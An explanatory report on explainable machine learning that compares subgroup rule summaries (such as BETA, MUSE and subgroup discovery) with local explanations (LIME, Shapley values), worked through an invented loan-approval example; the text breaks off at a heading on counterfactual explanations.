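# Global explanations by data subgroup and local explanations of single predictions

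## What global, subgroup and local explanations describe

Global and local explanations describe how a trained machine-learning model behaves. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the data, often by dividing the data into subgroups and stating what the model does in each. A local explanation describes why the model gave its prediction for one case. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of complicated models understandable to people.

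A trained model is a program that its developers fitted to recorded examples, called training data, instead of writing a decision procedure by hand. In most work on subgroup explanations, these data form a table. Each row is an instance, such as one loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. The model takes the features of an instance and returns a prediction, for example "approve" or "reject".

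Some models, such as a short decision tree, need no separate explanation because anyone can read their handful of yes-or-no questions. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a neural network can take millions of multiplications to make a single prediction, and no human can follow the exact path from input to output. Banks, courts and hospitals may still have to decide when to rely on such a model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lists biased and even discriminatory decisions among the risks of leaving it opaque.

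One way to make a model understandable is to train only readable models. The other is to explain the model after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. This doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the explanation is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

### Global, local and regional explanation

Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a model that recommends whether to play tennis. Their global explanation is a small tree that shows how the model reaches its recommendation for any day. It starts with the weather outlook and, if the day is sunny, moves to humidity, where high leads to "don't play" and normal leads to "play". Their local explanation covers a single day, when the model recommended playing because the outlook was sunny and the humidity normal. A local explanation can also be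 a list of attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used methods, produce such attributions.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that fits both scopes. Let f be the model and let A be a region, that is, a set of possible instances. Choose a class of candidate models, such as sets of rules. Write L(T, f, A) for how badly a candidate T approximates f on A, and Ω(T) for how complicated T is, measured for instance by its number of rules. Then T is an explanation of f on A if it meets two requirements:

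- L(T, f, A) is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate can reach on A.
- Ω(T) is no more than κ, a ceiling on complexity.

For a global explanation, A is the whole range of instances on which people mean to use the model. For a local explanation, A is everything within some distance r of one instance. The rest of the definition stays the same. Because the requirement on error is relative, the best candidate can still pass when every candidate approximates the model badly, so the actual error is always worth checking.

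A regional explanation falls between global and local ones and is meant to hold for every instance in one part of the data. Molnar notes that applying a global method to a subset of the data is enough to produce one. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "cohort explanation" and treats global and local explanations as two ends of a scale, where the global end is more concise and the local end is more faithful. Its method averages local attributions within groups, and the user sets the expected number of groups. A single group gives a global explanation, while one group per instance gives a local explanation for each instance.

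That picture is helpful, but it fits best when the global and local explanations have the same form. A three-line rule list and a table of attributions for one applicant differ in form as well as in how many people they describe.

### Conditions, subgroups and rules

A condition is a test on one feature. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, write it as a feature, an operator and a value, such as "age ≥ 50". Several conditions joined by "and" define a subgroup, which contains the instances that satisfy all of them. Adding a condition either shrinks the subgroup or leaves it unchanged.

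A rule is an if-then statement that pairs a subgroup with a prediction. A decision tree can be written as a set of rules, because each path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf, is a chain of conditions that leads to a prediction. Researchers also nest rules, so that an outer condition picks out a population and inner rules apply within it.

Three numbers describe how good a rule or a set of rules is. Coverage, which some papers call support, is the number or share of instances that satisfy a rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those instances for which the model predicts what the rule states. Fidelity applies to the explanation as a whole and is the share of instances on which the explanation, used as a predictor, agrees with the model. An explanation is called a surrogate when it is a simple model fitted to the complicated model's predictions. Usage varies between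 papers. For example, State and colleagues use "fidelity" for what this report calls precision at a leaf of a surrogate tree.

### An invented example: 1,000 loan applicants

Suppose a bank's model has made decisions about 1,000 applicants, and an analyst divides them into three groups by income and debt ratio (the share of income that goes to paying debts). All the figures are invented.

| Group | Conditions | Applicants | Model approves | Model rejects |
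|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income under 30,000 and debt ratio above 40% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| B | Income of at least 30,000 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| C | Income under 30,000 and debt ratio of 40% or less | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The analyst then summarizes the model as rejecting group A and approving groups B and C. This summary agrees with the model on 190 + 665 + 60 = 915 applicants, so its fidelity is 91.5%. Its precision is 95% in groups A and B but only 60% in group C. Because every applicant falls into exactly one group, fidelity is the average of the three precisions, weighted by coverage. Group C has a tenth of the weight, so the summary can be nearly useless there and still have an overall fidelity above 90%.

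The 91.5% fidelity should be compared with a baseline of 73.5%. The model approves 735 of the 1,000, so the summary "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 73.5%.

Three lines describe how the model treats the whole applicant pool. They show an auditor that low income together with heavy debt nearly always goes with rejection, and that an income of 30,000 nearly always goes with approval, whatever the debt. The table also shows that group C needs a closer look, since something other than income and debt ratio must be separating the 60 approvals from the 40 rejections. But the auditor learns about group C only if the analyst reports precision for each group, because the figure of 91.5% alone would hide the problem.

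The errors also mostly affect rejected applicants. The model rejected 265 people, and the summary wrongly lists 75 of them (28%) as approved, 35 in group B and 40 in group C. It is wrong about only 10 of the 735 people the model approved. Rejected applicants are presumably the most likely to ask for an explanation.

For each of the 10 approved members of group A, the summary wrongly predicts "reject" and doesn't explain the exception. With one such applicant, the model may have given weight to fifteen years with the same employer. Or the applicant's debt ratio may be 41%, just over the analyst's cutoff, while the model has no cutoff there. The group figures can't show the reason because they are the same for all 200 members. A local explanation would start from this applicant's own features and try to find it.

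*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) quantifies the difference between local and global explanations. For a given instance and a small set of features, local relevance is the probability that the model gives the same prediction to a random instance with the same values on those features. Global relevance is the average of local relevance over randomly drawn instances. In the paper's own loan example, income alone may be enough to explain one applicant's rejection, but across all applicants, both income and debt-to-income are needed to identify groups that the model treats consistently.

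The same calculation works for group A if we use group membership in place of exact feature values. For a rejected member, the chance that a random member of A got the same decision is 95%. For an approved member, it is 5%. The average over all 200 members is 90.5%, which is slightly too low for the 190 who were rejected and far too high for the 10 who were approved.

### Partitions, overlapping rules and lists of notable groups

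Groups A, B and C form a partition, meaning that every instance falls into exactly one subgroup. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) formally require that the regions together make up the whole feature space and that no two regions share a point. A reader therefore needs to look up only one group for any applicant.

The rules in many rule-based explanations overlap or leave some cases uncovered, though people often read them as partitions. Suppose the analyst instead writes a set of rules that includes "reject A" and "approve anyone with at least ten years at the same employer". An applicant from group A with twelve years at the same employer satisfies both rules, which contradict each other, so the set needs a way to break ties. It also needs a default for applicants whom no rule covers. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues break ties in favour of the rule that agrees with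 the model more often. Their default is the model's most frequent prediction among the uncovered instances.

If the employment rule has a precision of 90% and "reject A" has a precision of 95%, "reject A" takes precedence, and the explanation's prediction for this applicant is rejection. Someone who read only the employment rule would expect the opposite. In effect the tie-break ranks the rules, so nobody can rely on a single rule without checking whether a higher-ranked one also applies. The method of Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues reduces this problem by penalising overlap and rewarding coverage when it selects rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules form a partition.

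Subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining, produces a different kind of description, a list of notable subgroups in which some quantity is distributed differently than in the data as a whole. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure, which scores every candidate subgroup with a formula for how interesting it is and returns those with the highest scores. The returned subgroups often overlap heavily, and they may leave much of the data undescribed because the procedure does not require them to cover all of it.

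In the loan example, the overall approval rate is 73.5%. Group A's rate is 5%, which is 68.5 percentage points away. Group B is 21.5 points away and group C is 13.5. A search for the groups that deviate most would rank A first and C last, so a short list of notable groups would probably leave out C, the group in which the summary is least reliable.

The order also depends on the formula. Small groups can deviate widely by chance, so most methods combine deviation and size into one score. If each gap is multiplied by the group's share of the applicants, B (15.05) moves ahead of A (13.7). Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object to combined scores because each one implicitly commits the user to a particular trade-off between deviation and size. They instead look for the subgroup that deviates most above any minimum size the user chooses.

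The main theorem connects notable groups to partitions. If the data divide into regions, and the target quantity has the same distribution throughout each region, then for any minimum size, at least one best subgroup consists of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Real data will fit this assumption only roughly. Still, it follows that someone with a good partition can work out the notable groups from it, but can't rebuild the partition from a list of those groups.

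### The model's predictions and the true outcomes

In the loan example, the conditions describe the applicants and the percentages describe the model. The table has no data on who repaid a loan. If half of the 190 rejected members of group A would have repaid in full, the rule "reject A" would still have a precision of 95%, because its precision depends only on how often it matches the model's decisions.

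Researchers make the same separation when they fit surrogates. Fossemò and colleagues train theirs on the neural network's predictions instead of on labels from people, and Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues count disagreements with the model rather than with the truth. An auditor should want a surrogate to reproduce all of a bad model's mistakes, as one with perfect fidelity does.

Subgroups can also be used to describe how accurate a model is. Siegl and colleagues look for groups in which a model is unusually accurate or inaccurate, which requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions. Their example is a medical model that performs badly on women from rural areas. Such a finding is useful, but it does not necessarily show what the model predicts for that group. Two reports can therefore use identical subgroup definitions but describe different things about the model.

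### How much detail to give up

The analyst could have written a shorter summary. "Reject incomes under 30,000, approve the rest" omits the debt ratio and has a fidelity of 89.5%, two points lower. The analyst could also have added conditions until all 85 misdescribed applicants were in correctly labelled groups. At the extreme, the summary would have one line per applicant, which would give it perfect fidelity but make it too long to read.

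How soon a description becomes unreadable depends partly on human psychology. Koriche and Bounia cite research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. They add that the number of values per feature also matters, since four features with five values each make 625 combinations.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from the model on some inputs. In its general form, the theorem does not establish how many inputs those are or whether they matter. Rao therefore separates the average error from the worst-case error. The loan summary has an average error of 8.5%, but in the worst case it gives the wrong decision, as it does for 85 people. Rao also shows that an explanation can be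 much simpler and still accurate if it only has to hold in a limited region. This favours local explanations, although each region needs its own explanation.

The positions differ on how much detail about individuals can acceptably be lost to make a description short enough to read. Someone who favours subgroup summaries will accept 85 wrong entries to get three lines that an auditor can check against the whole applicant pool. Someone who favours local explanations will reply that the approved member of group A asked about one decision, and that a statement about 200 people does not explain that decision, however accurate it is on average.

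## The case for summarising a model with rules over subgroups

Advocates of subgroup summaries usually have in mind someone who must approve, audit or deploy a model. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model needs to know, before using it on patients, how it behaves for older people, smokers and people with other illnesses. Thousands of explanations of single predictions wouldn't help until somebody had sorted them by type of patient, which would be most of the work.

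*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) lists four things that experts outside machine learning, such as doctors and policymakers, want to know about a model: what it has learned, how certain it is about each piece of that knowledge, what it relied on for a particular prediction, and when it is likely to fail. Only the question about a particular prediction needs a local explanation.

Readers also need to know where each statement applies. Lakkaraju and Caruana raise this objection to describing a whole model with a selection of local explanations, as LIME allows. Each explanation may be fine for its own instance, but the reader can't tell which one to use for the next instance. A rule includes the conditions under which it applies. An auditor who doubts the rule that rejects group A in the loan example can pull those 200 records, look up the model's decisions and find the 10 exceptions.

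### From trees to decision sets

The early work extracted decision trees. TREPAN builds a tree from a neural network step by step. Ming and colleagues borrow its main idea, that a trained model can label any number of invented instances, so a shortage of real data need not limit the summary. They estimate how the features are distributed in the training data, draw new instances from that distribution, label them with the model, and fit a list of rules to the result. State and colleagues use a simpler version, fitting a tree at most three questions deep (so no more than eight leaves) to a neural network's predictions on existing data.

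A decision tree assigns each input to exactly one leaf, so no two of its rules can conflict, as *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) observes. But every path starts with the same test, even for subgroups to which that test is irrelevant. A tree that closely copies a complicated model can also grow past a hundred nodes, and few people will read a tree that large.

A decision list is an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that fits an instance determines the prediction. The loan summary could read: if income is at least 30,000, approve; otherwise, if the debt ratio is above 40%, reject; otherwise, approve. Lists have no overlaps or gaps, but each rule depends on all the rules above it. Someone who read only the middle rule would conclude that the model rejects people with heavy debts, although it approves 95% of those on higher incomes. Nobody can keep track of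 what the earlier rules have excluded in a list of several hundred, a length that Ming and colleagues warn about. They filter out rules with low coverage or low precision before showing the list.

The rules in a decision set are unordered, so each rule states all of its own conditions and a reader can understand it by itself. However, the rules can again overlap or leave gaps, which BETA, the method of Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, is designed to limit.

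### How BETA and MUSE choose their rules

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) develops BETA into a method called MUSE, which has the same structure and almost the same mathematics. Both methods produce a set of nested rules called a two-level decision set. Each rule is a triple (q, s, c), where q is the outer condition, such as "smokers over 50", s is the inner condition and c is the prediction. The rule covers an instance that satisfies both q and s.

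The method needs only the data and the model's predictions, and it works as follows:

1. A standard data-mining algorithm, Apriori, collects every combination of conditions that holds for at least a minimum share of the data. This is frequent-itemset mining. The MUSE experiments set the minimum at 1%, or about 330 people in a dataset of 33,000.
2. The combinations go into two pools, ND for outer parts and DL for inner parts. By default the pools are identical. If a user wants to know about exercise and smoking, ND keeps only the combinations made of those features.
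3. Every pairing of an outer part, an inner part and a prediction becomes a candidate rule.
4. A search picks the set of candidates that scores best on fidelity, lack of ambiguity and brevity.

The loan summary shows what the score measures. It can be written with two outer parts. The first, "income under 30,000", has one inner rule for each level of debt. The second, "income of at least 30,000", has a single rule with no inner condition.

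| Measure | What it counts | Loan summary |
|---|---|---|
| disagreement | Instances that a rule covers but labels differently from the model, added up over the rules | 85 |
| ruleoverlap | Instances that satisfy two rules at once, added up over all pairs | 0 |
| cover | Instances that satisfy at least one rule | 1,000 |
| numpreds | Conditions in all the rules together | 5 |
| featureoverlap | Features that appear in both outer and inner parts | 0 |
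| size | Rules | 3 |
| numdsets | Different outer parts | 2 |
| maxwidth | Conditions in the longest single part | 1 |

The first five measures enter the objective, which is to maximise λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄ + λ₅f₅. The weights λ set how much each term counts. With N instances, and W for the number of conditions in the longest candidate, the terms are:

- f₁ = 2W·|ND|·|DL| − numpreds
- f₂ = W·|ND|·|DL| − featureoverlap
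- f₃ = N·(|ND|·|DL|)² − ruleoverlap
- f₄ = cover
- f₅ = N·|ND|·|DL| − disagreement

The large constants keep every term from falling below zero, as the theory requires. The other three measures have hard limits, which in the MUSE experiments were 20 rules, 7 conditions in any one part and 5 outer parts.

Coverage needs a separate reward because disagreement counts errors only among people covered by a rule. A summary with only the rule "reject group A" would have a disagreement of 10, far below 85, but would leave 800 applicants undescribed.

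According to both papers, finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They argue that the objective is submodular (an extra rule adds less value the more rules there already are) and that maximising submodular functions is NP-hard in general. This shows only that the wider class of problems is hard, not that this version is. Checking every possible set is still infeasible. With 100 candidates in each pool and two possible predictions, there are 20,000 candidate rules and about 4 × 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 20 of them.

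The method therefore uses local search, starting from the single best rule and deleting or swapping rules while the score rises by more than a tiny factor. It repeats this on the remaining candidates and keeps the best result. For k limits, the theorem behind the search guarantees a score of at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. With k = 3, this is a little under 0.19, or about one fifth.

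This guarantee is even weaker than it sounds, because the fifth refers to the score, not to fidelity, and the score includes those large constants. A summary with no rules has no disagreements, overlaps or conditions, so it gets the full value of every term except f₄. With 100 candidates in each pool and equal weights, the constant in f₃ alone is 100 million times N, while full coverage could add only N. The empty summary therefore scores over 99.9999% of the maximum and would satisfy the guarantee without explaining anything about the model.

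The proof also has a gap, because the theorem requires each limit to be a matroid and the cap of five outer parts is not one. In a matroid, whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. Five rules with five different outer parts are permitted, and so are six rules that all share a sixth outer part, but adding any of the six to the five would exceed the cap. The case for BETA and MUSE therefore has to rest on how well they work in practice.

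### How closely the rules matched the model

Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA on a five-layer neural network that labelled people as depressed or healthy. The data came from an online health-records portal and covered the medical history, symptoms and demographics of about 33,000 people. With 5 subgroups, BETA's rules agreed with the network for about 85% of people. LIME needed about 20 neighbourhoods to reach the same agreement. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, and between 1% and 2% of people fell under overlapping rules.

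These results are decent for such a short summary, but they need some qualification. At 85% agreement, the summary still gets the network's prediction wrong for about 5,000 people. The 85% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the network predicts "healthy", since a one-line summary that always said "healthy" might already score well. The comparison with LIME counts neighbourhoods rather than length, even though a LIME neighbourhood holds one linear model and a BETA subgroup can hold several rules. The coverage and overlap figures partly reflect the settings, because in the MUSE version the authors adjusted the weights until coverage was about to drop below 95% or overlap was about to rise above 5%.

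The advantage is narrower against other rule-based methods. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared MUSE with interpretable decision sets, an earlier method that they retrained on the network's predictions, and the two did about equally well for a given number of rules. MUSE's advantage was that its rules were shorter. It reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. The BETA paper gives about 85% at the same length. Ten conditions is still well above the four or five variables that Koriche and Bounia cite as the limit of what people can hold in mind.

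The BETA comparison used one dataset. The MUSE paper adds records of about 86,000 bail defendants and 21,000 school students and reports similar results for them, but its fidelity curves again cover only the depression data. This evidence is too narrow to treat "5 against 20" as a general ratio.

The option to choose the features is perhaps the more useful contribution. Across 100 runs with randomly chosen features of interest, MUSE achieved the same fidelity with about 22% fewer rules than a version of interpretable decision sets that split the data on those features and then explained each piece separately. Choosing the subgroups and the inner rules together evidently reduces the number of rules needed.

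*Incremental XAI* (2024) raises a different objection, that MUSE may use different features in each subgroup. One group's rules might use age and smoking and the next group's exercise and insomnia, so a reader can't easily compare them or remember both. This is a real drawback for an auditor, who often wants to know how two groups compare. The paper proposes explaining the largest group first and describing the remaining groups by how they differ from it.

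### Rules from inside tree ensembles

BETA and MUSE use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. But many models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which already contain rules because they combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each instance satisfies one rule in every tree, so a 320-tree ensemble applies 320 rules to one applicant, and those rules may predict opposite outcomes. Summarising such a model therefore requires selecting a few rules worth reading.

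Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, summarise tree ensembles with answer set programming, in which the user specifies what an acceptable answer must look like and a solver searches for the best one. They turn every path in every tree into a candidate rule, which gives at most K × 2ʰ candidates for K trees of height h. They then compute statistics for each rule, such as its coverage and accuracy, and discard any rule with more than 10 conditions or less than 2% coverage. They also discard a rule if another is at least as good on both accuracy and coverage and better on one. The solver chooses from the remaining rules. An auditor who wants a different kind of summary, such as one with fewer than 30 conditions in total, can add a line to the program.

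Across 14 public datasets, the selected sets averaged between 1 and 2.6 rules. RuleFit, an established method that puts rules from a random forest into a weighted sum, used from 3 to 736 terms. On a dataset of congressional votes, a single rule from one type of ensemble matched the model on 93% of cases, compared with 97% for about 300 RuleFit terms.

On a dataset of chess positions, the compression went too far. The solver reduced about 9,600 candidate rules from a random forest to one rule with a fidelity of 53%, while RuleFit reached 97% with 276 terms. The explanation agreed with every prediction that White could win and with almost none of the others, so it was effectively predicting a White win for every position. A single rule with that prediction adds nothing, because positions not covered by a rule already default to the most common outcome, which here is "White can win".

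This is partly because Takemura and Inoue score candidate rules by how well the rules predict the true outcomes, without considering fidelity to the model. They suggest adding fidelity as a criterion. Their current method is better at finding a short classifier inside an ensemble than at describing the ensemble.

### Looking only for unusual subgroups

A rule set has to account for nearly everyone. An auditor with limited time may want only the groups that stand out, which is what subgroup discovery returns. One classic score, weighted relative accuracy, is the product of gap and size from the loan example with a sign added. For a subgroup S and an outcome of interest, it is:

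share of the data in S × (rate of the outcome in S − rate of the outcome overall)

For group A, with rejection as the outcome, the score is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.265) = 0.137. Among 1,000 applicants, this means the model rejects 137 more people in group A than it would at the overall rate (190 instead of 53). Group C scores 0.0135 and group B scores −0.1505. The three scores add up to zero, as they must for any partition, because rejections above the overall rate in some groups are offset by rejections below it in others.

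Scores of this type can mislead when groups are small. Yang and colleagues simulated one group that differed from the background and a larger group that did not. They scored both by multiplying size by a different measure of deviation. When the group that differed had 30 instances, the score ranked the larger group first more than 20% of the time. They instead propose learning a partition of the data with a tree, then adding regions one by one until the subgroup reaches the user's minimum size. Across 19 datasets, this method had the best average rank over a wide range of minimum sizes. Part of its advantage is that it can find subgroups made up of several separate regions, which a search for a single rule will miss.

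Auditors often want to compare two populations, but an ordinary search for unusual subgroups can miss those where the two differ. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, give the example of people aged 45 to 70 with 12 to 14 years of education. This group's wages look almost the same as everyone else's, so the search would miss it, but men's and women's wages within the group differ considerably.

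The method looks for a subgroup s that maximises G(s) × E(s) − λC(s). E measures how far the outcomes of the two populations differ within the subgroup. G measures the subgroup's size as the geometric mean of the shares of each population in it, raised to a power that the user can adjust. A subgroup with 40% of the men and 10% of the women would count as 20% before any adjustment. C penalises subgroups where outcomes still depend on other features, because those features might explain the gap. The method can also search for subgroups where the two populations have similar outcomes despite differing overall. In heart-disease data, where men have a much higher rate overall, it found similar rates for men and women among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate.

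The paper also uses the method to find where two models differ in their errors. An auditor could use the same search, with a single model's decisions as the outcome, to find where the model treats men and women most differently. The search alone would not establish that sex caused the difference. Even with C at zero, that conclusion depends on assumptions about how sex, the other features and the outcome are related.

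Subgroups can also explain why a model's behaviour changes after deployment. Suppose that next year group A shrinks from 20% of the bank's applicants to 10% and group B grows from 70% to 80%. The approval rate rises from 73.5% to 82.5%, although the bank uses the same model and it treats each group as before. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a change among its causes. Here, the share of applicants on low incomes has fallen from 30% to 20%, and the share of low-income applicants with heavy debts has fallen from two thirds to a half. The effect of each shift depends on which happens first, so the method averages over both orders. Income accounts for about 6.7 of the 9 percentage points and debt for about 2.3.

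For models other than a single tree, the method leaves some of the shift unexplained and reports how much. In one test on a random forest for breast cancer, the average predicted rate of malignancy was about 25 percentage points lower in later cases than in early ones. When Bewley and colleagues tried each of the forest's 100 trees as the source of subgroups, the unexplained share of the shift ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. For neural networks, they grow a surrogate tree designed to keep this share small. The method suits a bank that already knows its approval rate has moved and needs to know whether the model or the applicants caused the change.

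### When the data have no readable features

The case for subgroup rules assumes features that readers understand, such as age and income. But a condition on one pixel, or on one of the thousands of numbers inside a language model, means nothing to a reader. The 2019 MUSE paper left images to future work. Researchers have since tried to find understandable features for such cases, often with language models.

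*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses readable concepts to describe the groups of images on which a classifier fails. One known failure involves land birds photographed over water, and the method indicates that the absence of forest contributes to this failure as well as the water. These descriptions help a developer fix the classifier, but they don't summarise what it does with other images.

Progress has been faster for graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. On the Cora dataset, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method reached 78.6% with 318. The new method reached 99.9% on PubMed with 31 rules. It starts from logically guaranteed explanations of single nodes, but the guarantee does not carry over to the global rules.

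In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the rules. They first select typical nodes that together represent as much of the data as possible. For each typical node, the language model writes a short program that should return "true" for the nodes it represents and "false" for others. The system tests the program and sends its mistakes back to the language model for revision, until accuracy passes a threshold or the attempts run out. The language model then translates the final program into plain English. For example, a rule might describe a fraudulent account as one that makes more than ten transfers a week, averaging under $100, and differs from most of its neighbours. Writing the program first is sensible because anyone can run it and check it against the model, which isn't possible with a paragraph of prose.

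Models that read free text are harder to summarise with rules. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) aim to explain language models that screen text for harmful content. One such model wrongly flagged a cook's question about how to cut the heads off fish. For each decision, another language model proposes concepts for and against it, and the system discards any concept that the most influential words in the text don't support. The resulting explanation is that the model judged the fish question harmful because of "cutting off heads", despite the "culinary context". The system then merges similar concepts from many decisions into general rules, and separately checks that each broader label follows from the concepts it replaces.

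Across seven datasets and two screening models, fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%. The low end is little better than a coin toss, since there are only two possible answers. Without the check on mergers, fidelity for one model on one dataset fell from 88% to 5%. In a study with 18 people, those who had read the rules correctly predicted the screening model's decisions 60% of the time, against 58% for readers of a simpler word-based explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gajcin and colleagues say that participants struggled to understand the rules.

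A deeper difficulty with such conditions is that deciding whether a text contains "distressing imagery" takes judgement, whereas records show whether an applicant's income is under 30,000. If a language model makes that judgement, the auditor has a second opaque model to worry about.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, avoid that judgement by taking the conditions from the classifier itself. They translate its internal activity into words from its own vocabulary, record which words become active for each text, and fit one shared rule to the classifier's decisions. On six two-way tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm, a single internal word reproduced 76.7% of decisions on average and 16 words reproduced 88.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would have matched between 50% and 57.2%. On the five tasks that allowed a comparison with words that appear in the text, 16 internal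 words reached 91.6%, while 32 words from the text reached 74.6%.

These figures are about as good as BETA's on the depression records, and they come from data with no ready-made features. But the method needs access to the classifier's internals, which an outside auditor may not have, and the 16-word version is a weighted scorecard instead of a set of if-then rules. The rules can also mislead someone who reads them as plain English. Gao and colleagues caution that the words are names for internal events and don't carry their ordinary meanings. In one example, "worse" and "amazing" were both active for a text that contained neither, and the classifier labelled the text negative.

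## The case for explaining each prediction separately

Local explanations are useful to people who ask about one decision, such as rejected loan applicants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things such a person might want from an explanation: to understand why the model made the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better result next time.

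*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a model from trusting a single prediction. A doctor whose software predicts flu has to decide whether to act on that prediction for one patient. If the doctor can see that sneezing and a headache counted towards flu and the lack of fatigue counted against it, they can compare this with what they know about the patient.

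There is also a technical argument. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) observes that researchers had traditionally called a model interpretable if they could summarise all its behaviour succinctly. A complicated model may have no such summary, but a simple explanation can still hold in a limited region, as Rao showed. Any smooth curve looks straight up close, and *OptiLIME* (2020) uses this (Taylor's theorem) to argue that a linear explanation should be more accurate over a smaller neighbourhood. This argument is weaker for tree ensembles, whose predictions stay flat and then jump.

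### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

1. Describe the instance in parts that a reader can understand, such as the words of a text, patches of an image, or ranges of values in a table.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words, greying out patches or replacing values at random.
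3. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the model, x is the instance and g is a candidate explanation. This resembles the definition by Fossemò and colleagues, except that a weight πₓ that fades with distance replaces the region with a hard edge. For linear explanations, the two terms are:

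- L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over the copies. Here z is a copy as the model receives it, and z′ is the same copy as a list of which parts it keeps. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight fades.
- Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This single explanation was enough to raise the suspicion that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and the training data confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

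Suppose a simplified version of the bank's model gives every applicant a score equal to their group's approval rate (5% in group A, 95% in B and 60% in C). If LIME splits income at 30,000 and the debt ratio at 40%, and otherwise keeps its default settings for tables, it gives a member of group A weights of about −67 percentage points for low income and −32 for heavy debt. Its linear model predicts a score of about 15% for this applicant, while the bank's model gives 5%. They differ because debt matters only at low incomes, and a sum of two weights can't represent that.

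### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that instance and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used SHAP method on Shapley values.

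Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's average prediction over instances that share this instance's values on the features in S. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials average over all the orders in which someone could learn the features one at a time, so φᵢ is the average change in the prediction when they learn feature i.

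With two features there are only two orders. Suppose that 100 of the 700 applicants in group B also have heavy debts. For a member of group A, the four averages are:

| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% |
| Low income | 23.3% |
| Heavy debt | 35.0% |
| Both | 5.0% |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 50.2 points and debt then lowers it by another 18.3. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 38.5 points and income lowers it by another 30. Averaging the two orders gives −40.1 for income and −28.4 for debt. These add up to −68.5, the difference between this applicant's score of 5% and the average score.

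Lundberg and Lee use the term "local accuracy" for this exact total. They also require that a feature missing from the input get no attribution (missingness), and that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features (consistency). They proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME's explanations under its usual settings do not, as the gap between 15% and 5% illustrates.

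The theorem doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). Finding instances that share several exact values is hard, so practical versions often treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones with values from the whole dataset. In the loan example, two thirds of low-income applicants have heavy debts, but this method would assume the overall rate of 30%. The attributions become −46.5 for income and −22 for debt. Their total is the same, but the gap between them has doubled.

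### Counterfactual explanations

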